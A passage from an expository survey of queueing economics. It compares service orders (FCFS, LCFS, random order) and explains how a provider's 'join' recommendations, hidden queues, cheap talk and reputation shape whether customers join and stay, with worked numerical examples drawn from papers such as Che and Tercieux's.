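In Naor's example, with V = 5 and λ = μ = C = 1, customers let the line grow to five people when a cap of two would be best for them as a group. Hassin (1985), in *On the Optimality of First Come Last Served Queues*, argued that last-come, first-served (LCFS) service corrects this without a cap or a toll. Everyone who arrives joins, because they go straight to the front and can leave later. The line stops growing when the person at the back gives up. All later arrivals go ahead of that person, so staying delays nobody else, and only that person bears the consequences.

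Suppose two people are in the system, and the one at the back plans to leave if a third arrives. The next event is equally likely to be an arrival or a completed service. The person at the back therefore gets the service with probability 1/3, and waits an hour on average before either getting it or giving up. Staying is worth 5/3 − 1 = 2/3. With three people in the system and a plan to leave at four, the probability is 1/4 and the average wait is an hour and a half, so staying is worth 5/4 − 3/2 = −1/4. The person at the back therefore leaves as soon as a third person arrives, so the line never stays above two.

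Che remarks that Hassin's note contains no formal proof, and supplies one. It shows that the customer at the back of a line of length K wants to stay exactly when raising the cap from K − 1 to K would increase total welfare. Platz and Østerdal (2017), in *The Curse of the First-in-first-out Queue Discipline*, similarly find that when people choose when to arrive, FCFS is the worst order for welfare and LCFS is the best.

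Che lists practical drawbacks of LCFS. A customer who has lost their place at the front can leave and rejoin as the newest arrival, unless the provider checks identities. Interrupting a service can waste work, although not in the model, because exponential service times are memoryless. People also strongly resent seeing later arrivals go first.

*Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (Leshno, 2022) addresses the opposite problem, that people will not wait long enough. The work grew out of efforts to improve how Quebec assigns nursing home places. Places come in two kinds, and applicants differ in which kind they prefer. An applicant offered the wrong kind can accept it or keep waiting. Somebody takes each place as soon as it comes free and everyone else goes on waiting, so the total cost of waiting is the same whoever takes it. Welfare then depends only on how many applicants get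 the kind they prefer, so the planner wants them to wait for it.

Under FCFS, the expected wait for the preferred kind rises in proportion to the number of people already waiting for it, from very short when few are waiting to unacceptably long when many are. Leshno proposes making the expected wait vary less. SIRO does this by lengthening it for people who join a short line and shortening it for those who join a long one, so more people are willing to wait.

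The effect appears even with λ = μ = C = 1 and at most two people in the system. Let a be the expected wait of someone alone in the system, and b the expected wait of someone with one other person present. Someone alone waits half an hour on average for the next event, which is equally likely to be the completion of their own service or the arrival of a second person, so a = 1/2 + b/2. With two people present, the next service completion takes an hour on average, and half the time it is the other person's, so b = 1 + a/2. Solving these equations gives a = 4/3 and b = 5/3. Under FCFS, the corresponding waits on joining are 1 and 2.

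An earlier version of Leshno's paper goes further with a rule called load-independent expected wait, which gives newcomers just enough priority that they expect the same wait whatever queue length they find. In the example, this requires serving the newer of two people next with probability 2/3, and everyone expects to wait 3/2 hours on joining.

| Order of service | Wait on joining an empty system | Wait on joining one other person | First customer's remaining wait once a second joins | V/C needed if joiners cannot leave | V/C needed if they can |
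|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCFS | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SIRO | 4/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Equalising rule | 3/2 | 3/2 | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| LCFS | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The last two columns give the lowest V/C at which the system will hold two people. If customers cannot leave after joining, only their expected waits on joining matter, and the equalising rule has the lowest threshold, 3/2. But this rule takes priority from the first customer when a second one arrives. If V/C is 3/2, the first customer then expects to wait two more hours for a service worth only an hour and a half of waiting, and leaves. If customers can leave, SIRO has the lowest threshold, 5/3, because giving either person more than an even chance of the next service lengthens the other's expected wait beyond 5/3 hours.

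SIRO still cannot fill the second place in the running example, where V is 1.5. The provider in the earlier sections filled it by hiding the line, and Leshno recognises that a simple message suggesting whether to wait can have the same effect as changing the order of service.

### What waiting reveals when the line is hidden

Suppose again that customers cannot see the line and the provider says "join" when fewer than two people are present. If everyone who joins stays until their service ends, Little's law again implies that a customer who hears "join" has an expected wait of 1.5 hours, under any order of service that keeps the server busy while people are waiting. Suzuki and Hayashi (1970) proved that the expected wait is the same across a class of service orders. However, the orders differ in what customers learn after they join.

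Under SIRO, a customer's rank by arrival is irrelevant, and all they need to estimate is whether they have company. Write c for the probability that they do, given that they are still waiting. Three things change it:

- A customer who is alone gets company at rate 1, which adds 1 − c.
- A customer with company loses it at rate 1/2, when the other person gets the service. This subtracts c/2.
- Customers who are alone finish twice as fast as those with company, so the people still waiting increasingly have company. This adds c(1 − c)/2.

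Together these give

dc/dt = 1 − c − c²/2.

When the customer joins, c is 1/2, so it rises at a rate of 3/8 an hour. It levels off at √3 − 1, or about 0.73, where the right side is zero. The residual wait is 4/3 if the customer is alone and 5/3 with company, which averages to 4/3 + c/3. This average starts at 1.5 and climbs towards 1.58.

Under LCFS, a customer's average remaining wait is two hours if they are alone, one hour if they are the newer of two people, and three hours if a newcomer has displaced them. The three hours consist of one for the newcomer to finish and then the two hours of someone who is alone. Nobody starts out displaced, so the average wait on joining is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 hours.

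The newer of two people is always the next to finish, so this case becomes rare among those still waiting. Let r be the probability of being displaced divided by the probability of being alone. It satisfies

dr/dt = 1 + r − r²,

so it starts at 0 and approaches (1 + √5)/2, about 1.62. In the long run, 62% of the customers still waiting have been displaced and 38% are alone, and their average residual wait is 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 2 = 2.62 hours.

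The table compares the three orders, with the share of joiners still waiting in brackets.

| Hours in the queue | Residual wait under FCFS | Under SIRO | Under LCFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (100%) |
| 1 | 1.33 (55%) | 1.56 (50%) | 1.89 (44%) |
| 2 | 1.25 (27%) | 1.57 (26%) | 2.15 (24%) |
| 4 | 1.17 (5%) | 1.58 (7%) | 2.45 (9%) |
| Long run | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.62 |

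The service is worth exactly 1.5 hours of waiting, so a customer who is indifferent about joining expects to wait that long. Under service in random order (SIRO) and last-come, first-served (LCFS), that customer's expected remaining wait rises above 1.5 hours almost immediately, and they want to leave. The equalising rule also fails, because the expected remaining wait climbs towards 1.84 hours.

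These figures assume that everyone else stays, so they show only that customers would not all join and stay. It is less clear what they would do instead. Che suggests that they might leave at random times, or join intending to leave soon.

Under SIRO, the provider can restore obedience by admitting fewer people. If it says "join" only two thirds of the time when one person is present, the residual wait starts at 1.4 hours and approaches 1.5 without passing it. Everyone stays, and throughput falls about 6%, from 0.667 to 0.625 an hour. Under LCFS, the same approach lets the provider admit only one in six of the customers who arrive when one person is present, which lowers throughput by nearly a fifth, to 0.54. It also has to turn the others away, because a newcomer goes straight to the front and would join even if told not to.

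### Why the spread of waiting times matters

The order of service changes the spread of waits but not their average. Che illustrates this with three customers. Suppose they arrive at times 0, 1 and 2, and services finish at times 1.5, 2.5 and 4. Under FCFS, the waits are 1.5, 1.5 and 2 hours. Under LCFS, the second and third customers each finish half an hour after arriving and the first finishes last, so the waits are 4, 0.5 and 0.5 hours. The average is 5/3 hours in both cases.

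Suppose a customer knows these times but not which of the three customers they are. Just after half an hour, an FCFS customer has learned nothing, since none of the three would have finished by then, and expects to wait another 1.17 hours. An LCFS customer who is still there knows that theirs is not one of the two short waits, so they must have arrived first and have another three and a half hours to wait.

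Any order other than FCFS at some point lets a later arrival finish before an earlier one. Swapping their finishing times leaves the average wait unchanged and brings the two waits closer together. Repeating such swaps eventually produces FCFS, so its waits are the least dispersed of any order.

In the running example, the standard deviation of the total wait is 1.32 hours under FCFS, 1.55 under SIRO and 1.94 under LCFS. An exponentially distributed wait with the same average of 1.5 hours would have a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, and its residual wait would never change because the distribution is memoryless. The standard deviation is lower than this under FCFS and higher under SIRO and LCFS, which is consistent with the direction in which their residual waits move.

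People usually defend FCFS as fair. Che and Tercieux connect that fairness to incentives, since an order of service that spares people very long waits also gives those still in the queue less reason to expect one.

### When only FCFS will do

Che and Tercieux also prove that for every order of service other than FCFS, there is a regular environment with a single-server queue in which customers will not obey the optimal cutoff policy, whatever the provider tells them.

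The proof uses queues with a cutoff of 2, μ = C = 1 and V = (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ), which is the wait that a customer expects on joining. The running example is the case λ = 1. The probability that the newer of two customers gets the next service, written s, is 0 under FCFS, 1/2 under SIRO and 1 under LCFS.

When arrivals are rare, a customer who has just joined is almost certainly alone. A second person arrives at rate λ and, with probability s, gets the next service, which adds an hour to the first customer's wait. The residual wait therefore starts to rise at a rate of about λs. The customer also reconsiders whether they started second and whether they have since moved up, but these two inferences cancel except for much smaller terms. Since the customer was indifferent when they joined, any rise makes them want to leave. More information cannot prevent this, by the merging argument from the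 static model.

By the theorem, each rival order does worse than FCFS in some environment, but not necessarily in every one. In Naor's example with V = 5, suppose the provider enforces the best cap of two. The longest expected wait is then three hours, for the displaced customer under LCFS, and the service is worth five. Customers therefore stay under all four orders in the table of thresholds, so the provider can choose among them on other grounds. FCFS becomes necessary when the provider has pushed customers to the point of indifference, as a provider who maximises throughput does.

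The theorem also leaves out some orders that differ from first-come, first-served. Che and Tercieux's definition of a different order depends only on what happens when two people are present, and requires the newer one's share of the service to stay above a fixed positive level as the arrival rate changes. The theorem does not cover a provider who serves two people in order of arrival but draws lots among three or more, because the queues in its proof never hold more than two people. It also does not measure the loss from using another order, which was modest for SIRO in the running example.

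### Orders that work whatever the parameters

The best cap depends on the arrival rate, the service rate, the value of the service and the cost of waiting, and a provider may not know all of these. In *A Characterization of Optimal Queueing Regimes*, Scarsini and Shmaya (2024) ask which orders of service lead customers to the welfare-maximising outcome for every combination of these parameters. In their model, customers can see the state of the queue and leave at any time, and the provider neither charges them nor turns them away.

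Such an order is called universally optimal. The necessary and sufficient condition is that the provider puts a newcomer at the back only if the line cannot have been longer at any time since the system was last empty. Otherwise, the newcomer has to go ahead of somebody.

LCFS with a takeover of the server satisfies this condition because nobody joins at the back, while FCFS violates it because everybody does. Some less extreme orders also satisfy it, including one where the provider has numbered priority slots and a newcomer takes the best free slot and keeps it. If three people hold slots 1 to 3 and the one in slot 1 finishes, the next arrival takes slot 1 and goes ahead of the other two. A newcomer goes to the back only if the occupied slots run consecutively from 1. In that case, the line cannot have been longer at any point since the system was last empty, because the person in the worst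 slot always finishes last. Scarsini and Shmaya add a new order in which each newcomer's score is the number of people they find on arrival, and lower scores go first.

The condition extends Hassin's argument. The person at the back of a line that has reached the best length makes the decision that sets the maximum length. While the line stays at that length, a newcomer who goes behind that person will leave at once, so this harms nobody. Once the line has shortened, newcomers go ahead of that person, so he or she can stay without delaying anyone.

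Every universally optimal order must therefore sometimes interrupt a service. Suppose two people join an empty system and one of them finishes. The line has been longer than it is now, so the next arrival must go ahead of the only person left, who is already being served. The only purpose of the interruption is to change who waits longer when the line grows, since it does not make the server any faster.

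The recommendations conflict because these orders are meant for a different problem from Che and Tercieux's. Scarsini and Shmaya's provider cares only about customers, cannot hide the line, and has to correct customers' tendency to stay too long. A provider that can refuse entry gets the same welfare from FCFS with the right cap, even if the line is visible, and never has to interrupt anyone. But it needs to know the parameters to set that cap.

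## Which changes to the assumptions break the result?

Che and Tercieux prove that a provider can do no better than a cutoff, service in order of arrival and no information beyond recommendations. Their proof assumes that the queue is regular and in its steady state, and that customers are identical, know what the service is worth, pay a waiting cost proportional to time and do not choose when they arrive. Real queues violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but some violations undermine the result much more than others.

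### When a long line attracts more arrivals

Regularity requires that arrivals do not speed up by more than service does as the line grows. This condition may fail at a restaurant if passers-by take a line outside as a sign of good food.

Che and Tercieux construct an extreme case in which the theorem fails. A single server finishes one customer per hour, and the cutoff is 4. Customers arrive at a rate of one per hour when the system is empty, very rarely when it holds one or two people, and very rapidly when it holds three. The line rarely grows past one person, but when it reaches three, it immediately fills to four and refills whenever somebody leaves. In the limit, its length is 0 or 1 with probability 2/5 each and 4 with probability 1/5.

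A customer who hears "join" is therefore first in line with probability 2/3 and fourth with probability 1/3. The expected wait is two hours, which is exactly the longest wait the service is worth.

Waiting brings a customer closer to service but also makes it more likely that they started further back. If customers finish at rate h and the expected remaining wait is w, then w changes at the rate hw − 1. In the running example (λ = μ = C = 1, V = 1.5, a cutoff of 2), h is 1/2 and w is 1.5 at the start, so w falls at a rate of 1/4. In the counterexample, h is 2/3 and w is 2, so w rises at a rate of 1/3.

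If everyone else stays, the residual wait rises to about 2.18 hours after one hour of waiting and falls below 2 hours again only after two and a half hours. A customer would do best to join, wait about 47 minutes and then give up, because in those first minutes there is a good chance that they are first in line and about to finish. If they are still waiting after that, they are probably near the back.

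Regularity is sufficient but not necessary, so the result can still hold without it. Suppose the cutoff is 3, and customers arrive at a rate of 1/2 per hour when one person is there and 1 per hour when two are. This queue is not regular, yet the expected wait falls from 1.75 hours on joining to 1.62 hours an hour later. The counterexample to the result works only when the line is usually either very short or full.

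The other part of regularity concerns service. A shop that opens a second till only when the line is long violates it. Che and Tercieux use this part to prove that a cutoff is optimal, so such a shop may need a different entry rule.

### When customers know the time

The theorem assumes that arriving customers take their prior from the steady state. Che and Tercieux also prove a version for a queue that starts empty. Customers in this version know only that they arrived at a random moment in a long period, and the provider's policy cannot depend on time. As the period gets longer, the emptier stretch at the beginning matters less, and the average over the period approaches the steady state. The same policy is then optimal for the long-run average, as long as the provider gives customers' welfare some weight.

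But most people know what time it is. For the running example, where the service is worth 1.5 hours of waiting, the table gives the expected wait of a customer who hears "join" and knows that the line was empty, or full, a certain time ago.

| Hours since then | Expected wait if the line was empty | Expected wait if the line was full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.56 |
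| 4 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

Customers who know that the office has just opened are more than willing to join. They still follow the policy, but it may no longer be optimal, since the provider might use their extra willingness to admit a third person. Customers who know that a rush has just filled the line refuse to join, and they keep refusing for hours, though their reluctance weakens over time.

Arrival rates that vary over the day cause a similar problem. Suppose the service is worth 1.6 hours of waiting, and two customers arrive per hour in busy periods and one every two hours in quiet periods. The two kinds of period are equally common and last long enough for the queue to settle. With a cutoff of 2, customers told to "join" expect to wait 1.56 hours if they don't know which period it is, so they obey. If they do know, they expect to wait 1.67 hours in a busy period and 1.33 in a quiet one,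 so they don't obey "join" in busy periods.

The provider can respond by changing its policy on a timetable. In busy periods, it has to turn away a quarter of those who arrive when one person is already there. In quiet periods, it can raise the cutoff to 3. Che and Tercieux's theorem does not cover policies that change with the time, so it does not establish that such a timetable is optimal.

Under FCFS, a rush that begins after a customer has joined doesn't lengthen that customer's wait, because later arrivals go behind, but a drop in the service rate does. If the server slows to half speed, everyone's remaining wait doubles, and customers who were close to indifferent between staying and leaving will leave.

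### When customers dislike uncertainty

So far, customers have cared only about their expected wait, so the provider could merge all the messages that lead people to join. If customers also dislike uncertainty, merging can deter them from joining, because they no longer know which of the original messages applied.

*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) works out the best messages for such customers. In its queueing example, customers arrive at a rate of 0.95 per hour and the server finishes one per hour. A customer joins if the expected wait plus 2.5 times its standard deviation is at most 7.5. If customers could see the line, they would join with up to two people ahead of them.

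The best policy uses one "leave" message and four different "join" messages:

| Message | People ahead | Expected wait, in hours | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join 1 | 0 (76%) or 4 (24%) | 1.97 | 2.21 |
| Join 2 | 0 (59%) or 3 (41%) | 2.24 | 2.10 |
| Join 3 | 1 (64%) or 3 (36%) | 2.72 | 1.91 |
| Join 4 | 2 (93%) or 3 (7%) | 3.07 | 1.77 |

Each message pools a queue length the customer would accept with one they would not, and leaves them exactly indifferent. Messages with longer expected waits are more precise. Anunrojwong and colleagues call this a sandwich structure, because each pair of lengths fits inside the pair before it. If the provider merged the first and last messages in equal shares, the total would rise to about 7.7 and customers would leave.

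Customers join below a cutoff and stay away above it, so that part of the earlier result still holds. The extra messages add very little throughput. In this example, throughput is 0.730 per hour if customers can see the line, 0.785 with the best cutoff and a single "join" message, and 0.788 with all four messages.

The four messages also make it harder to keep customers in the queue. Anunrojwong and colleagues do not consider this problem because customers in their model decide only once. As in the regularity counterexample, a customer who receives the first message is probably first in line but otherwise a long way back. If that customer has heard nothing after an hour and applies the same test to the remaining wait, the total has risen from 7.5 to 8.0, and they leave. Under the single "join" message, the total has fallen to 6.8. In this example, a provider whose customers can leave the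 queue would therefore probably do better with the single message.

Che and Tercieux conjecture, but have not proved, that risk aversion strengthens the case for FCFS and that exponential discounting weakens it. Risk aversion favors FCFS because FCFS gives the least dispersed waits. With exponential discounting, people gain more from a chance of very early service than they lose from an equally large delay, so they prefer dispersed waits.

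### When customers learn what the service is worth to them

Differences between customers can make persuasion easier, as in the earlier example of high-need and low-need users. Che and Tercieux expect their main logic to extend to customers who differ, with FCFS still desirable among customers of the same type. This is also a conjecture, and a model in which customers' needs change over time gives some reason to doubt it.

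In *Queueing to learn*, Margaria (2025) considers a very large number of customers who need a service repeatedly, such as entrepreneurs who apply for small loans. Each entrepreneur's project switches at random between profitable and unprofitable, and the entrepreneur learns which it is only when they receive a loan. Entrepreneurs can leave the line and rejoin it at any time without the lender knowing.

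An entrepreneur whose last loan paid off wants another one quickly, while the project is still likely to be profitable. One whose last loan lost money would rather wait until conditions have had time to change. This gives them different attitudes to an uncertain wait. Suppose projects switch in each direction at a rate of once a month, and the average wait for a loan is half a month:

| Result of the last loan | Chance of profit after a fixed wait | Chance of profit after a random wait |
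|---|---|---|
| Profit | 68% | 75% |
| Loss | 32% | 25% |

The random wait here has an exponential distribution, so the successful entrepreneur has a good chance of getting a loan almost at once. The unsuccessful entrepreneur would waste such an early loan.

Margaria proves that offering two queues is optimal if waiting costs nothing. One serves entrepreneurs in order of arrival, and because there are so many of them, everyone in it has the same fixed wait. The other serves them in random order and has a longer average wait. Entrepreneurs with a recent loss choose the first and those with a recent profit choose the second, so the lender can infer recent results that it could not observe.

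Margaria's lender cannot make the second queue riskier than random order, because people would leave and rejoin as newcomers if their expected remaining wait ever rose above a newcomer's. This rules out last-come, first-served (LCFS). A similar requirement kept customers in Che and Tercieux's queue, although in Margaria's model people would leave to rejoin.

A single first-come, first-served queue is best if customers dislike waiting enough, because sorting them by their willingness to wait uses up their time. Information about the line doesn't affect this result, because the queue is so large that customers can infer nothing from the time they have waited.

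Margaria's result is consistent with Che and Tercieux's theorem, but it counts against extending the theorem to every group of customers separately. Random order works better for the entrepreneurs who have just made a profit, even though they are alike.

### When nobody knows how good the service is

Customers may also be unsure about the quality of the service, such as the skill of a restaurant's new chef. Hiding the line can then affect what they believe about that quality.

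*Optimal Queue Length Information Disclosure When Service Quality is Uncertain* (Guo, Haviv and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the service is worth 2 with probability 0.33 and 1 otherwise. Waiting costs 1 per hour, customers arrive at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and the server can finish 1.1 per hour. Before anyone knows the quality, the provider commits to a rule for whether to show customers the queue.

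| Rule | Customers joining per hour |
|---|---|
| Always show the line | 0.344 |
| Always hide it | 0.348 |
| Hide it if quality is high, show it if quality is low | 0.395 |
| The same, but also hide it a quarter of the time if quality is low | 0.421 |

The best rule works like the shop's "join" message. The provider hides the line for low-quality service just often enough to make customers who can't see it indifferent about joining. Customers who can see the line know that quality is low, and join only if nobody is there. Those who can't see it believe that quality is high with probability 2/3, which makes the service worth 1.67 on average. This equals the cost of waiting if everybody joins, so they all join.

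Guo and colleagues prove that, as with known quality, the provider should always hide the line if few customers arrive and always show it if very many do. For arrival rates in between, they find numerically that the provider should often choose at random whether to show it. They also show that, under certain conditions, a welfare-maximising planner benefits from randomising at any arrival rate, whereas with known quality such a planner should always show the line.

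The model allows the provider only to show or hide the line, but recommendations can do better. In its example, suppose the provider says "join" when the line is shorter than 4 if quality is high, and shorter than 2 if quality is low. Customers who hear "join" gain slightly on average by joining, so they follow the recommendation, and 0.454 customers join per hour. Uncertain quality therefore does not make recommendations less useful on arrival, although this calculation assumes that everyone who joins stays.

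Customers may be less likely to stay if they are unsure how fast the server works. Suppose a customer knows they are first in line and that the server finishes, on average, either one customer per hour or one every four hours, with equal probability. They expect to wait 2.5 hours. After an hour without service, they think the slow rate is more likely and expect to wait another 3.04 hours. Under FCFS, time in the queue was reassuring because it suggested that the customer had moved up, but this customer is already first.

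According to Margaria, customers in *Strategic Experimentation in Queues* (Cripps and Thomas, 2019) don't know the service rate and learn about it from the length of the queue and from seeing others give up. One customer's departure can therefore change what the others believe. Che and Tercieux note that work of this kind is meant to explain why people abandon queues, so it does not establish which information policy a provider should use.

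### When people choose how early to arrive

In most of the models so far, customers arrive at random. Before a concert or a product launch, though, people choose how early to come, and a line forms because each wants to be ahead of the others. Hirsch and Tang (2025), in *Cued to Queue*, study a food pantry that gives a fixed number of parcels at noon to the first people in line. There are more people than parcels, and each person privately knows how many hours of waiting a parcel is worth to them. Nobody leaves after joining.

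This is an auction in which people bid with their waiting time. If the pantry shares no information about the line, those who value a parcel most arrive earliest and get the parcels. Sharing information about the line can change this order.

Suppose there are three people and two parcels, and values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If people arrive strictly in order of value, someone who values a parcel at three hours joins one hour before noon. If the pantry announces this arrival, the other two know that only one parcel is left and that each of them values it at less than three hours. With more competition, someone whose value is close to three hours would want to have joined an hour and a half before noon. That moment has passed, so they join at once, as does anyone else with a value above two hours. If both rush, chance decides who gets the parcel.

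Hirsch and Tang define sudden bad news as news that fewer parcels remain than people thought, and that leaves their outlook worse than at any earlier point. They prove that any policy with some chance of releasing such news sometimes gives parcels to the wrong people. Such policies include announcing the length of the line at a fixed time, announcing when it reaches a certain length, and announcing each new arrival. They conjecture that bad news would cause no rush if it came out continuously.

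A rush is not necessarily harmful. When chance decides who gets a parcel, people have less reason to come early and spend time in line, which benefits nobody. Whether the time saved is worth the poorer matching depends on the hazard rate of the values, which is the chance that someone's value is almost exactly v, given that it is at least v. If the hazard rate rises with v, few people have values far above the rest, and a policy that can release sudden bad news gives higher total welfare than silence. If it falls with v, a few people value the parcel very highly, so it matters more that they get one, and silence is better.

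The comparison is simplest with two people and one parcel, in the extreme case where a lottery replaces the line. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour, the line gives the parcel to the person who values it more, but wastes so much time that welfare is only 1/3 of an hour, compared with 1/2 for the lottery. If the probability that a value exceeds v is 1/(1 + v)², the hazard rate falls as v rises, and welfare is 4/3 hours with the line and 1 hour with the lottery.

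Silence has another drawback if people have to travel to the pantry. Some who would make the trip for a parcel stay at home because the line may already be full, and parcels can go unclaimed. The pantry can prevent this by promising to announce when the line is full, and saying nothing else. Anyone who has heard no announcement knows that a parcel is left, so nobody makes a wasted trip. The announcement doesn't cause a rush either, because no parcels are left to claim by then. Hirsch and Tang prove that no information policy gives higher welfare than this one if the hazard rate never rises. If the hazard rate falls throughout, this policy is strictly better than silence and than any policy that can release sudden bad news.

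The pantry's announcement is equivalent to "do not join" in the earlier queues, and no announcement is equivalent to "join". A policy close to recommendation-only can therefore be best here too, but for different reasons and only for some distributions of values. Hirsch and Tang leave open which policy is best when values have a rising hazard rate.

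## Will the sender follow the announced policy, and do customers respond as predicted?

Nearly every policy so far has relied on commitment, but a customer who can't see the line can't check whether the provider is keeping its promise. In the running example (λ = μ = C = 1, V = 1.5), the provider promises to say "join" only when fewer than two people are in the system. If it says "join" to a trusting customer when two are already there, the server completes one more service. That service takes an hour, in which the server would otherwise have completed two thirds of a service, so the lie gains the provider a third of a service on average. The customer waits an average of three hours for a service worth only an hour and a half of waiting.

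A provider who wants only throughput and cannot commit to a policy would, like the shop, always say "join", so customers would ignore the message. Each would then join with probability 1/3, as if the provider had said nothing, and throughput would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Adding more messages would not help, because the provider would always send whichever one brought in the most people.

### When unverifiable messages still work

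Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't verify them. *We Will Be Right with You* (Allon, Bassamboo and Gurvich, 2011) studies delay announcements of this kind. Customers weigh the service against the wait, as before, and know that the firm chooses its announcements in its own interest. The firm earns R per service but bears a cost H for each hour a customer waits (lost goodwill, say), so it too has a reason to limit the line.

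Suppose customers join after one message and leave after another. The firm can send either message at any time, so it effectively controls who gets in. Allon and Bassamboo (2011) point out in *The Impact of Delaying the Delay Announcements* that the firm must then be getting its preferred admission policy, since otherwise it would send different messages. That policy is a cutoff, and the messages work if customers are willing to obey that particular cutoff.

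By the earlier calculation for λ = μ, the firm in the running example wants to raise the cutoff from K to K + 1 as long as (K + 1)(K + 2) is less than 2R/H. Customers will obey a cutoff of 1 or 2, but not 3, because those told to join would then wait two hours on average.

| R/H, in hours | Cutoff the firm wants | Response to "join" | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | Customers obey | 0.50 |
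| 3 to 6 | 2 | Customers obey | 0.67 |
| Above 6 | 3 or more | Customers obey about a third of the time at most | 0.33 to 0.36 |

In the first row, the firm wants the same cutoff as customers who can see the line, so it could just as well announce the exact length. In the second row, it gains by not saying whether the customer would be first or second, which Allon and colleagues call intentional vagueness. The best policy under commitment therefore still works without commitment if an hour of a customer's waiting costs the firm between a sixth and a third of what it earns from a service. In the last row, the firm's interests differ too much from the customers' for that policy to work without commitment.

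Even where announcements can influence customers, they may have no effect. If customers ignore every announcement, the firm has no reason to make them informative, and customers are then right to ignore them.

The words also do not need to be literally true. Allon told Kellogg Insight (*We Will Be Right with You*, 2010) about a firm that told callers they were first in line if they were anywhere from first to tenth, and second if they were anywhere from eleventh to twentieth. Callers who know this practice can still learn from "first in line" that they are among the first ten.

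Allon and Bassamboo also let customers hang up, and find that those who joined in these equilibria have no reason to do so, because the longer they have waited, the more likely service is to start in the next moment. This matches Che and Tercieux's result for first-come, first-served (FCFS) queues, but does not require the sender to commit to a policy. The result does not by itself cover callers who learn immediately that they have to hold. Allon and Bassamboo mention two other reasons a rational caller might leave. The service may lose value over time, or the caller may suspect that the system has dropped them.

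### Does caring about customers remove the temptation?

A provider that cares about customers has less reason to lure them into a long wait, so its announcements may seem more trustworthy. They are in the running example, where a provider that cares only about customers' welfare faces the same trade-off as a firm with R = 1.5 and H = 1. It wants a cutoff of 1, as customers do.

The argument fails in Naor's example, where V is 5. The best policy that customers will obey has a cutoff of 4, so the provider should say "join" to someone who finds three people ahead. That customer gains 1 by joining but delays everyone else by an hour, which lowers their combined payoff by 2. The provider is therefore tempted to say "do not join" and make the line sound longer than it is.

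Customers who foresee this will not fully trust a "do not join" message. In the best equilibrium, the provider says "join" only when the system is empty, and customers who hear "do not join" join anyway with probability 3/4. Welfare is 0.8 per hour, compared with 2 under commitment and 5/3 if customers can see the line, so a provider who cannot commit would do better to let customers see it.

The problem also arises outside queues. In *Cheap Talk to Multiple Receivers*, Dietrich, Le Quement and Tvede (2022) find that when receivers' actions affect one another, communication is noisy even if the sender wants to maximise the receivers' total payoff.

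Hospitals may have less trouble being believed. In the earlier example with high-need and low-need patients, messages work as well as enforcement if the provider gives low-need patients enough weight, and such a provider gains nothing by lying. If it gave both groups equal weight, it would prefer a lower cutoff than low-need patients accept, so it would exaggerate the congestion. *Managing Customer Expectations and Priorities in Service Systems* shows that information about customers' types can improve or damage a firm's credibility.

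### Can reputation replace commitment?

A call centre has a reason not to lie to callers today, because it needs callers to believe it in the future. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) examines how far this incentive can replace commitment. In the model, the sender cannot commit to anything and meets a new receiver in each period. Receivers see some record of past messages and their accuracy.

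The paper's example is an online seller who faces the shop's problem and whose goods are high quality a third of the time. If the seller could commit to a policy, they would recommend every good item and half of the bad ones, and sell in 2/3 of periods.

Without commitment, customers can punish a bad review by ignoring the seller for a while. The seller is willing to admit that an item is bad only if it expects lying to lose it at least as much in future sales as the current sale is worth. It then gains nothing from the lies that the commitment policy calls for, so its average payoff is at most 1/3, which is what it would earn by always telling the truth.

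Inaccurate reviews lower the payoff a seller can achieve, because customers sometimes punish an honest seller. If a review is correct with probability p, the seller's average payoff is at most (2p − 1)/(3p), or about 0.30 when p is 0.9.

Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match the commitment payoff only if receivers can check past states perfectly and the best policy never randomises. A seller can get around the second condition by tossing a coin under a cup before each sale, peeking at it, and recommending a bad item only if the coin shows heads. The customer lifts the cup after deciding whether to buy, and records the coin along with the review. The reviews then show whether the policy allowed each recommendation of a bad item.

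If reviews are inaccurate, a site can publish a coarse rating instead of the full record. The seller keeps a "good" rating through a long run of sales, and then the site counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, it rates the seller "bad" for a fixed time, during which customers ignore the seller. Customers never learn when the next count is due, so they can't tell when the seller can lie without getting a bad rating. Over a long run, bad luck averages out, so an honest seller almost never gets a bad rating. Payoffs can therefore get arbitrarily close to those under commitment.

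Some evidence suggests that aggregate records affect advice. In 2002, a self-regulating body for American brokerages required its members to disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. According to studies that Best and Quigley cite, the share of "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices became more responsive to the recommendations.

In the running example, a cutoff of 2 involves no randomising, which makes it easier to check whether the provider follows the announced policy. With V = 1.75, however, the provider says "join" at length 2 with probability 0.4, so a "join" that follows the policy at that length can't be told apart from one that breaks it.

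Customers also have to find out how long the line was, and their own wait is poor evidence of that. If the provider keeps its promise, 12% of customers still wait more than three hours. If it lies to someone who finds two people ahead, that customer has a 42% chance of waiting more than three hours. A single complaint about a long wait is therefore weak evidence of lying, but a long-run average would be informative. The average wait is 1.5 hours with the promised cutoff of 2 and two hours with a cutoff of 3. An auditor could publish the average without revealing the current length of the line, whereas a detailed public log would show customers that someone was told "do not join" a minute ago.

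This is only an analogy, because the state in Best and Quigley's model is drawn afresh each period, whereas lies told in one period can leave extra people in a queue in the next. Their theorem does not show that information about the average wait would be enough to make a queue's provider follow its announced policy.

In the laboratory, subjects' behaviour moved in the directions the theory predicts when experimenters varied whether senders could commit to a rule and whether they could lie. But some senders made too little use of commitment and revealed less than they should have when lying was possible. In a queue, a sender making that mistake would say "join" so often that customers stop following the advice.

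### Do people believe announcements?

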